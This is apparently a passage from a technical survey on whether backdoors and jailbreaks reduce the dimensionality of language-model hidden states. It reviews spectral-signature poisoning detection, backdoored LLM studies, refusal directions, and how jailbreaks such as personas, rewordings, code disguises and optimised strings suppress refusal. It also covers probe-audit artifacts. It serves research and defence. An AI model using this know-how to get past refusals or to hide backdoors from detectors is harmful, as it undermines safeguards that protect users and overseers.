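The ratio can fall because the scatter within the groups shrinks or because the scatter between them grows. On the true-or-false task, Parekh lists a distance between centroids, or group means, that rose from 0.20 to 14.5. If this is the distance between the means of the two answer groups, the scatter between them grew about 5,300-fold, because it depends on the square of the distance. The ratio fell about 11,600-fold, so the scatter within the groups would have only about halved, and nearly all of the apparent collapse would come from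 the groups moving apart. Even a ratio of 56 means that the states vary 56 times as much within the groups as between them, whereas complete collapse would bring the ratio to zero.

Parekh tracked the same task over one training run. The last column below is the ratio multiplied by the squared distance. Under the same assumption about the distance, this product is the scatter within the groups as a multiple of its value in the clean model.

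| Epoch | Attack success | Ratio | Distance between means | Implied scatter within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 2,062 | 1.72 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 12.9 | 30.1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 6.76 | 43.1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 96.0% | 14.0 | 28.6 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 81.0% | 0.40 | 220.7 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 163.4 | 1.03 |

By the final epoch, the ratio had fallen to 1.0 only because the gap between the groups had grown. The implied scatter within the groups was back to about its value in the clean model, so the triggered states were about as spread out as before. The ratio rose between epochs 2 and 5 and again between epochs 9 and 19, although Parekh describes it as falling steadily. It was lowest at epoch 9, when the attack was least successful, which is hard to explain if collapse produces the takeover.

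Parekh presents the finding as the reverse of Gu and colleagues' earlier one, since one backdoor seems to strengthen neural collapse and the other to weaken it. However, the two studies measured different groups of points. Gu and colleagues included every class, and their target class mixed clean and triggered images, while Parekh measured only triggered inputs.

Both results could come from a single backdoor. Suppose a target class has 90 clean images whose features all lie at 0 on some axis, and 10 triggered images whose features all lie at 10. Each group has zero variance, but the class as a whole has a variance of 9. A metric computed over whole classes would therefore show disrupted collapse, while one computed over the triggered images alone would show perfect collapse.

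### Spectral signatures

Mixing clean and triggered points can also make a cloud look lower-dimensional. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this effect to find poisoned training images. Suppose that a share ε of the examples in a class are poisoned, and that Δ is the vector from the poisoned examples' mean to the clean examples' mean. The covariance matrix of the whole class is then:

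C = (1 − ε) C_clean + ε C_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms average the covariances of the two groups. The last term adds variance only along the line between the two means, equal to ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between them.

For example, let both groups have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, with 5 percent of the examples poisoned and a squared distance of 200 between the means. The last term is 0.05 × 0.95 × 200, or 9.5, so one eigenvalue rises from 1 to 10.5 and the other 99 stay at 1. The eigenvalues add up to 109.5 and their squares to 209.25, so the participation ratio falls from 100 to 109.5²/209.25, or about 57, although no direction has lost any variance.

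The size of the drop depends on the measure and on the mixture of clean and triggered examples. The last column of this table shows what would happen with equal numbers of each and the same distance between their means.

| Measure | Clean only | 5% triggered | 50% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 100 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 57 | 8.3 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 87 | 39 |
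| 95 percent component count | 95 | 95 | 93 |

A cloud of only triggered examples would have the same values as the clean cloud, so anyone who reports a dimension for a backdoored model has to say whether the cloud contained both clean and triggered inputs.

To find the poisoned images, Tran and colleagues train a network on the suspect data and collect its features for one class at a time. They centre the features, find the direction with the most variance, and score each image by its squared position along that direction. They then remove the highest-scoring images and train a new network from scratch. In the example above, clean points would score 1.5 on average and poisoned ones about 181. Tran and colleagues proved that the leading direction separates the groups well whenever the squared distance is at least 6/ε times the largest variance in any direction within either group. The squared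 distance in the example is 200, which exceeds the threshold of 120.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10. The leading singular values of the features, which show how much the images vary along the main directions, changed much as the formula predicts:

| Class contents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
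| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The second and third values in the poisoned classes are close to the first and second in the clean ones. Poisoning seems to have added one new direction at the top and left the old ones in place below it. In the main tests with 500 poisoned images, one round of removal left at most seven of them, and the retrained networks responded to the trigger barely more often than clean networks. The method failed on raw pixels, so the network itself must have widened the gap between poisoned and clean images.

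The signature disappears if the attacker can keep the two means close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose features largely overlap with those of the target class. The spectral signature test flagged 135 of the 800 images in the class, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned images.

It can also fail when some other difference dominates the variance. Parekh used a related spectral score to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. In one model, whose backdoor worked on 99.5 percent of inputs, the triggered input scored higher than the clean one in 99 percent of pairs. In another, whose backdoor always worked, it scored higher in only 59 percent. Parekh attributes the drop to the leading direction separating the two answers instead of the two kinds of input. A classifier trained on labelled examples still separated the inputs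 perfectly, so the hidden states did contain information about the trigger.

In language models trained on computer code, the success of a spectral signature defence can depend heavily on its settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, varied the number of leading directions used for scoring, the model that supplied the features and the share of examples removed. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one of these scenarios, the backdoor worked every time after a defence with the usual settings, but only 4.3 percent of the time after a defence with better ones. Failing to find a spectral signature is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor has left no trace in the spectrum.

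### Evidence from backdoored language models

No study appears to have measured the effective rank or intrinsic dimension of hidden states in a backdoored language model. Fay and colleagues came closest with their work on password-locked models, but their measurements were topological. Other recent work mostly locates the hidden states of triggered inputs without showing how many dimensions they occupy.

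Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plotted the last token's final-layer state in a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B and found that triggered inputs formed clusters outside the normal data. When they planted further backdoors in the same model, the new triggered inputs clustered near the old ones. They suggest this happens because the new training overwrites the old backdoor's output, so the different triggers come to produce similar replies. The plots used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. It doesn't preserve cluster sizes or the distances between clusters, so a tight cluster in the plot may not be tight in the model.

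*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a different pattern in a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat, where adding a trigger to harmful prompts moved their hidden states towards those of benign prompts in the middle layers. The difference may come from what the backdoors do. The backdoor in this paper makes the model answer harmful requests, much as it already answers benign ones, while the first one that Lin and colleagues examined adds to the reply a fixed word that clean inputs don't require.

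By the mixture formula, triggered inputs that form a separate cluster add variance to the pooled cloud in one direction and could lower its participation ratio, while triggered inputs that join the benign ones might leave the ratio almost unchanged. Neither pattern determines the dimension of the triggered inputs on their own. A direction that separates triggered inputs from clean ones also does not necessarily control the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) draws this distinction for triggers that make a model switch language.

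The closest spectral measurement, made on gradients rather than hidden states, points towards expansion. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient of the output layer for each example in four question-answering datasets. They took the gradient's 16 largest singular values, calculated the entropy of their shares, and scaled it from 0 to 1. Poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones, so their gradients spread over more directions. Filtering out high-entropy examples removed every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, along with some clean ones.

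Zhao and colleagues explain the difference in entropy by saying that a poisoned example has to teach the model both its normal task and the response to the trigger. Answer length may be a simpler explanation, because the poisoned answers all had an extra phrase inviting the user to click a link. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per predicted token, and each term contributes at most one direction. If training counts only the tokens of the answer, a clean answer of three tokens can have a scaled entropy of at most 0.40, while a poisoned answer of twelve tokens can reach 0.90. Adding a harmless phrase of the same length to clean answers would show how much of the difference depends on the backdoor.

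## Jailbreaks and the refusal direction

Whether a safety-trained model refuses a request depends heavily on where its hidden state lies along a few directions, and many jailbreaks move the hidden state along them. The number of directions that control a behaviour is separate from the number in which hidden states vary, so a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing while its hidden states still vary in as many directions as before. Movement along the refusal directions is therefore not evidence of dimensional collapse.

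### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, had a direction that controlled refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction, then kept the candidate vector that best controlled refusal on other instructions.

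Removing this direction from the models' hidden states largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. The models refused harmless requests when researchers added it, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. A model can therefore lose most of its refusals and keep most of its other abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the intuition that a model under an attacker's control represents fewer things at once. The evidence is indirect, because a jailbreak changes the prompt rather than directly editing the hidden states.

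One of the results already suggested that a model can decline a request without this direction. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 80 percent of harmful requests in a benchmark when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 23 percent when given its usual one, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the model still followed the system prompt because the edit left its ability to follow instructions intact.

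Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found more refusal directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, using optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the cones gained dimensions, the weakest sampled directions controlled refusal less well, and this decline was faster in smaller models.

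Five perpendicular directions need not be five separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the hidden states in later layers also moved less along a second, perpendicular direction, so the two were evidently connected. They therefore searched for directions whose prominence at every layer did not change when they removed the others. They found several, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than removing the single direction from the 2024 method.

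Prompts can reduce a model's activation along at least one of these independent directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of text to do this, and the resulting prompts jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time. Since they built the strings for this purpose, the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work the same way.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported similar results using a different method in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further to refuse jailbreaks and examined how its hidden states shifted. One dominant direction predicted refusal, and smaller ones responded to features such as role-play, hypothetical stories or a particular method of attack. Some of the smaller directions strengthened the dominant one and others weakened it.

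Refusal thus seems to depend on a handful of directions. That is few compared with the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state, but not compared with the participation ratio of about ten that Reblitz-Richardson measured at the token where the decision to refuse can be read off. It is therefore worth calculating how losing these directions would change the dimension.

### Losing a direction can raise the dimension

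In a hypothetical example, half the hidden states come from harmful requests, which the model refuses, and half from harmless ones, which it answers. Each group has a variance of 1 in each of 101 directions, and the two means are 6 units apart along the refusal direction. By the mixture formula used for backdoors, this gap adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 6² = 9 to the variance along that direction. The covariance matrix of the combined states then has one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 1, as in the earlier worked example, so the participation ratio is again 60.5.

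If a jailbreak moves every harmful request to the harmless side, the gap closes, the largest eigenvalue shrinks to 1, and the participation ratio rises to 101²/101, or 101. The model has lost the signal that triggered refusal, and its hidden states occupy two thirds more dimensions than before. Stable rank and effective rank also rise to 101, while the 95 percent component count stays at 96. A jailbreak that only halved the gap would still raise the participation ratio to about 96.

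Whether losing a direction raises or lowers the participation ratio depends on how much variance that direction carried. Shrinking an eigenvalue slightly raises the ratio if the eigenvalue is larger than Σλ²/Σλ, which is 1.8 in this example, and lowers it if the eigenvalue is smaller. If the large eigenvalue had belonged to the requests' subject matter and one of the hundred small ones to the refusal direction, deleting the refusal direction would have lowered the ratio from 60.5 to 59.7.

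Deleting one principal direction can lower the participation ratio by at most 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but can raise the ratio by much more. Deleting five could lower it by at most 5, and a drop near 5 would require each of them to carry about as much variance as a typical remaining direction. So if a jailbreak produced a large collapse, most of it would have to come from something other than the missing refusal signal. For example, the model might process the request differently in later layers once the signal was gone.

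The same gap can also produce an apparent collapse if the comparison leaves out harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in its plain form, so all the hidden states lie on the refusal side and the participation ratio is 101. Jailbreaks then move 27 percent of the requests across the 6-unit gap, matching the success rate in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The variance along the refusal direction rises to 8.1, and the ratio falls to about 71. The successful and failed jailbreaks each still have a ratio of 101 when measured separately.

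This matters for interpreting *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a model's hidden states for harmful and benign content become harder to tell apart as the model writes more of a harmful reply. The paper also measures how predictable each token of such replies is to a model. After the first token, the next several were about as predictable to the safety-trained Llama 3 8B as to the version without safety training, so the training had done little to discourage a harmful reply that was already under way.

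A loss of separation between safe and harmful content isn't evidence of fewer dimensions, even though one could describe the merging of two groups of hidden states as a collapse. In the example, closing the gap reduces the total variance from 110 to 101 but raises the participation ratio. Separation could also decline because each group spreads out, which might raise or lower the dimension, depending on the directions of the spread.

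### Harmfulness and refusal

Many successful jailbreaks make a harmful request look less harmful inside the model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find a harmfulness direction, they paired each harmful request with a harmless rewrite that kept most of the same words, then averaged the differences in hidden states at the last token of the instruction. Effective jailbreaks generally made the hidden states at that token align less with the harmfulness direction. This decrease was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

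However, the types of jailbreak that lowered harmfulness most were not the most successful. Hiding the request in a series of poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops, but worked only 33 percent of the time on Vicuna 13B. Asking the model to play an evil confidant caused a smaller drop in Qwen1.5 14B and worked 97 percent of the time.

Comparisons between individual prompts show a closer link. In their study of wrapped requests, Luo and colleagues found that successful attacks had a lower average harmfulness score than failed ones in all five families of wrapper, though three families had only two successes each. The attacks that got past the model's defences tended to look harmless, which helps to explain why a score that measures harmfulness ranked them below the failed ones. When Luo and colleagues set a filter to block about 6 percent of benign prompts, it stopped 42.5 percent of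 the failed attacks but only four of the 27 successful ones. But successful attacks could have low scores whether their hidden states were tightly bunched or widely scattered.

Some jailbreaks succeed even though the model still represents the request as harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a template token after it. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then examined successful jailbreaks of three kinds. In a late layer of Llama, each kind had a different pattern:

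| Attack | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model to adopt | Active | Suppressed |
| Request reworded by another model | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The model complied with the reworded requests even though the refusal direction was active. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks work by turning that direction off, and with Chua and colleagues' claim that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt. The hidden states may have reached the refusal side too late in the network to change the reply, or the measured direction may capture only part of what controls refusal, as the work on cones suggests.

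The number of separate safety directions also varies by layer without any attack. Around layer 12 of Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincided, while in later layers they were close to perpendicular. Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate both directions together on harmful requests, which brought the directions closer together in the trained layers. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.7 in Llama and 4.8 in Qwen, so these models were harder to jailbreak when their safety directions were less distinct.

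Studies seem to disagree about what happens after the model starts to reply. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction became active again while the model wrote its harmful answer, strongly for persona and reworded attacks and moderately for code. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and benign content become less separable as the reply continues. The results may differ because Chua and colleagues measured only the first 32 tokens of the reply. They may also differ because Chua and colleagues built their direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones. Such a direction could respond to the harmful text the model has just written, whether or not that text still prompts the model to stop.

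*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* presents another exception to harmfulness suppression. It plots Llama-2 7B's hidden states for 150 prompts per category. Successful jailbreaks lay near harmless requests at layer 5 but among harmful ones by layer 15. The plots show only two principal components, which may not include the direction a targeted measurement would find. Suppression is common, but it seems to depend on the model, the attack and the layer.

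Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied suppression one feature at a time. In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for features that were more active when the model refused a request than when it handled a benign one. Switching off one of these features could turn as many as 82.5 percent of a set of refusals into compliance. They then compared refused requests with successful jailbreaks that asked for the same thing in different words. In the jailbreaks, other features inhibited the highest-ranked safety features two to four times as strongly, and the safety features' activity fell by up to 80 percent.

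Swain and Dutta tested whether the inhibition mattered by strengthening the features that inhibit a safety feature, while leaving the prompts unchanged. The safety feature became less active and the model complied more often with related requests. Strengthening random features had no such effect. This is good evidence that suppression helps cause jailbreaks.

A jailbreak that suppresses features may not reduce the number of dimensions in the hidden states. A feature that stays near zero on every prompt adds almost no variance, so suppressing it could remove a direction in which the hidden states vary. But the features that suppress it have to be active, and Swain and Dutta suggest that a request disguised as fiction activates features for stories. If these vary from prompt to prompt, they could add as many directions as the suppression removed.

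### Shared and attack-specific mechanisms

The collapse hypothesis would be more plausible if different jailbreaks all led to the same internal state. The best evidence that they share something comes from Ball and colleagues, who computed a jailbreak vector for each type of jailbreak by averaging the change in the hidden state at the last instruction token when they added the jailbreak to a request. The vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

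A vector from one type of jailbreak also worked against other types. Ball and colleagues took 240 to 280 jailbreaks that had succeeded on each model and subtracted one type's vector from the hidden states as the model replied. For every vector they tried, including those from role-play, formatting tricks and unreadable strings of characters, average success fell from 100 percent to 14 percent or less. Subtracting a random vector of the same length reduced it only to 57 to 71 percent. When the models were given plain harmful requests, adding the jailbreak vectors made them comply 27 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 19 percent for a random vector. In the version they published in 2026, they still conclude that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism.

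Jailbreak vectors can share a component and still move the hidden states to different places. Ball and colleagues compared 13 types of jailbreak in Vicuna 13B. If their 13 vectors all had length 1 and every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.5, each vector would be the sum of a part common to all 13 and an equally long part of its own, perpendicular to all the other parts. Without centring, the vectors would have a participation ratio of only 3.25, because the common part dominates. Centring would remove the common part and leave the vectors spread evenly in 12 directions, the most that 13 centred points can span.

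The actual hidden states also showed this variety. When Ball and colleagues plotted the changes for individual prompts, each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster, even the unreadable strings, which differed from one prompt to the next.

The vectors may also transfer between jailbreak types for a less interesting reason. A jailbreak vector is the difference between the hidden states for a jailbroken request and for a plain one that the model would refuse, so subtracting it may simply push the hidden state towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed that such a push can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so it might stop almost any jailbreak, however that jailbreak worked. To separate the two explanations, one could subtract the vectors on harmless requests and see whether the model still answers them.

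*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, in which Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained their probes to predict jailbreak success, appears to support the opposite conclusion. The probes were right at least 70 percent of the time in all five models, and more than 80 percent in three, on attack methods that were also in the training data. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on the missing one. Average accuracy was typically below 70 percent, and the probes often did worse than random guessing. They transferred better only in the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning.

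Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. But their probes could also have transferred poorly to unfamiliar attack methods because they learned to recognise the methods in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4 percent of the time and the best one 40 percent, so a probe could predict success well just by identifying the method. It would then fail on an unfamiliar method even if all jailbreaks shared a mechanism. Balancing successes and failures within each method, and not only across the whole dataset, would prevent this shortcut.

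Luo and colleagues got better transfer with a readout trained on attack outcomes. Given a successful and a failed attack from a wrapper family left out of its training, the readout ranked the successful one higher 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent on a separate collection of jailbreaks. Their wrappers were all templates around the same set of goals, so they probably differed less than Kirch and colleagues' methods, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that the readout would work on very different attacks. Together, the two studies suggest that success leaves more similar traces among similar attacks than among attacks of different kinds.

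Another possible shared mechanism is a drop in attention to the harmful request. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports this drop in several quite different attacks, and finds that it grows as the jailbreak becomes more effective. This might well produce a collapse. If the last token drew less information from the request, its hidden state would depend less on the particular request, and prompts with the same wrapper would have more similar states. But a complete collapse of this kind would make the jailbreak useless, because the model still needs enough information to answer the particular request.

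*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* adds some support for a shared direction within one model. The study tested the model in a default state and five others based on personality traits, with 50 requests in each. The average position of the hidden states along a single axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the jailbreak success rate in each state. However, this correlation rests on only six averages, and the axis was derived from the same requests and outcomes.

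The most recent evidence of variety comes from *TERM*, in which Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for seven families of jailbreak along three principal components. The families lay in different regions, some more spread out than others, and some overlapped with benign prompts. Dang and colleagues note that the plots can't show whether the families share a direction in the full space. But the plots make it unlikely that all seven occupy one compact region, because points that are close in the full space stay close when projected.

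Most of these findings would make sense if jailbreaks shared a common shift in hidden states but also differed by attack type. The shift explains why one jailbreak's vector can counteract another jailbreak, and the differences explain the separate clusters and at least some of the poor transfer. A single collapsed state fits the findings less well. Each family of jailbreaks could still be low-dimensional by itself, but prompts in a family also share wording, which alone could make their hidden states similar.

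### The missing measurement

As with intrinsic dimension, no published study appears to have compared the participation ratio or effective rank of hidden states from successful and failed jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues report an "effective rank", but it counts the directions in which safety training shifted the model. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compresses hidden representations with a rank-20 decomposition, but that rank was fixed in advance for every model.

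The nearest substitute is a count of active features. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and had another model judge which ones succeeded. They passed the last token's hidden state at layer 19 through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary, here of 65,536 features. Successful jailbreaks activated more features than failed ones. Of the 100 features that correlated most strongly with success, the average successful jailbreak activated 10.2 and the average failed one activated 5.3.

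Suresh and colleagues chose those 100 features for their correlation with success, which partly explains why they were more active in successful prompts. The total number of active features, which doesn't depend on that choice, was also higher for successful prompts. Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as distractions that keep the model from recognising a request it should reject. Spelling mistakes in ordinary text produced a similar increase. In a small model trained only on clean stories, a typo in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30 percent. A higher count may therefore indicate unusual text as well as a successful attack.

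The extra features would raise the dimension of the cloud of hidden states only if they varied between prompts. Still, if a jailbroken model represented fewer things at once, the results should have been the opposite.

Suresh and colleagues also trained the model to make its hidden states for successful jailbreaks resemble those for failed ones. Every successful prompt had the same training target, the average strength of each feature across all the failed attempts. On 1,988 prompts outside the training set, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 46 to 7 percent, while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. They don't report the dimension of the hidden states after training. But if the training had met its target exactly, the formerly successful prompts would all have had the same features at that layer, so their hidden states would have collapsed to roughly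 a single point in a model that refused them.

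## How a comparison can show collapse where there is none

Hidden states can occupy fewer dimensions in attacked runs than in clean ones even if takeover played no part in the drop. The argument for this artifact reading is short:

- Attacked and clean inputs differ in more than who ends up in control. They may also differ in wording, format, length and subject.
- Measures of dimension respond to those other differences.
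- A gap in dimension between the two sets therefore doesn't show, by itself, that takeover changed anything.

A measured collapse may still be real, but anyone who reports one has to estimate how large the gap would have been without a takeover.

### What separates attacked from clean inputs

The best evidence for the first premise comes from audits of probes that detect attacks. If a probe can tell the two sets apart using a difference other than the attack, the hidden states must encode that difference.

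In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on hidden states for about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. AUROC is the share of attack–benign pairs in which the probe scores the attack higher, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeats the test on 29 datasets and reports a similar fall for its best probe, from 0.998 to 0.918.

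Another of Fomin's classifiers used final-layer hidden states to identify which dataset a prompt came from, with 89 percent accuracy. Hidden states from the same dataset were also more alike than those from different datasets, with an average similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.66. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, attack-detection accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with the ones that identify attacks, so deleting the dataset directions is not a simple fix.

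In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes rely on by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful prompts but keep the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb became one about making "a bread". Probes with at least 98 percent accuracy on the original data labelled most of these harmless versions as malicious. On Llama 3.1 8B and one collection of harmful requests, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 21 percent. It recovered to 96 percent after GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, although the rewording may also have removed the oddness of phrases like "make a bread". A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using the language model, scored between 84 and 100 percent on the original task.

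Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied six models carrying out tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel applications. A classifier given only seven numbers, about the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, detected prompt injections with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The usual probes on hidden states reached 0.97 to 1.00.

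Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in a model that reads screenshots. Their probe almost perfectly identified screenshots with a malicious banner. But it could not reliably tell a malicious banner from a gibberish one of the same shape, position and colour in a test with 20 of each.

### How dimension responds to the text

These audits show that attacked and clean inputs differ in many ways, but they tested detection and did not measure dimension. The most useful evidence for the second premise comes from ordinary text. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) used persistent homology to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the token states within each of about 173,000 texts. The averages were about 7.5 to 8 for scientific prose, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays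 and fiction. Dimension was higher in texts with a more varied vocabulary and lower in texts that repeated words from sentence to sentence.

A jailbreak written as a story could therefore have a higher dimension than a benign encyclopedia article, and a harmful chemistry question could have a lower dimension than a benign story. Neither gap would depend on whether the model complied.

Pedashenko and colleagues also found that, after they controlled for length, dimension was almost unrelated to surprisal, which measures how unpredictable a text is. Viswanathan and colleagues, however, reported a link between the two. Length can't explain that link, because all of Viswanathan's prompts had 1,024 tokens, but the teams used different estimators, which might explain why their results disagree. It is therefore unclear whether matching attacked and clean texts for predictability would remove much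 of a gap in dimension.

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the instruction given to a text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, also changes the intrinsic dimension of the model's output.

Templates are probably the most common problem in attack data. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found that the intrinsic dimension of a dataset's hidden states reflects how freely its sentences combine their parts. Attack prompts often have very little of this freedom. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a randomly split dataset in which 70 percent of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. A text classifier got every prompt right on that split, but only 75.5 percent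 right on a test made up mostly of attack types left out of its training.

A template could lower the dimension of the bookshop assistant's hidden states. Suppose that across ordinary questions those states vary equally in 100 directions, with 60 depending on how customers phrase their questions and 40 on which book they ask about. The participation ratio is then 100. If an attacker puts every title into the same scene between two readers, the phrasing no longer varies and the participation ratio drops to 40, even if the assistant refuses every time.

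A shared ending, such as a backdoor trigger at the end of every prompt, can make last-token states more alike without lowering their rank. The round cloud from the discussion of anisotropy had a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions and a mean with a squared length of 100. If the shared ending halves every state's distance from the mean, the average cosine similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the participation ratio stays at 100. A study of anisotropy would therefore report a collapse that a study of effective rank would not. The participation ratio would fall only if the ending reduced the variation more in some directions than in others.

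Shared text can make real hidden states very similar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that the last-token states of questions with a common template had cosine similarities of about 0.9 in the early layers of Llama 3 8B. In the later layers, the states became less similar if information about the question's subject reached the last token.

Prompt length has the clearest effect when each cloud contains the tokens of a single prompt, because a shorter prompt supplies fewer points. If the true participation ratio is 50 for every prompt, the sample-size bias described earlier gives a measured value of about 25 for a 50-token attack and 45 for a 500-token benign page. The attack would seem to have lost almost half its dimensions.

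Pooling several families of attacks can have the opposite effect. Suppose the prompts in one family have a variance of 1 in each of 20 directions, which gives a participation ratio of 20. Pooling 11 such families of equal size, with equally spaced means that add a variance of 1 in each of ten other directions, raises the ratio to 30. Compared with a clean set whose ratio is 25, one family would show a collapse, but all 11 together would show an expansion.

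Pooling doesn't always raise the dimension, though. If the families lie so far apart that the gaps between them add a variance of 10 in each of ten directions, those directions dominate and the participation ratio falls to 14. Pooling subjects can affect the dimension in the same way as pooling families. A benign set usually covers many subjects and a set of harmful requests only a few, so the benign set may have more dimensions simply because it covers more subjects.

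### A formatting mismatch in real models

In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Yuki Nakamura measured how much one such mismatch changes a rank. The study compares the base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have had no safety training, with the chat models trained from them. Nakamura ran both models in each pair on 200 harmful requests and 200 benign factual questions. For each prompt, he subtracted the base model's last-token state from the chat model's to see what the later training had changed.

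Nakamura's "effective rank" is the number of components needed to account for 95 percent of the total, not the entropy measure of the same name. It is usually calculated without centring, so the total includes the average shift as well as the variation around it.

Researchers normally give the chat model its chat template and the base model plain text, so the differences mix the effect of training with the effect of formatting. Nakamura compared this usual method with several corrected ones. For the harmful requests, the number of components, averaged over layers, was roughly:

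| Method | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template for the chat model only | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template for both models | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Template for both, minus the average shift for benign questions | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Template for both, centred | 78 | 76 | 80 |

Using the same template for both models lowered the rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Since mismatched templates raise the rank, they could hide a real collapse in an attack study or create a false one, depending on whether they affected the attacked or the clean prompts. If someone measured clean prompts in Llama with mismatched templates and attacked prompts with matching ones, the rank would seem to fall by 74 percent even if the attack had no effect.

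The last three rows of the table describe the same cloud measured from different origins, so the sixfold difference between 12 and 78 in Llama comes entirely from centring.

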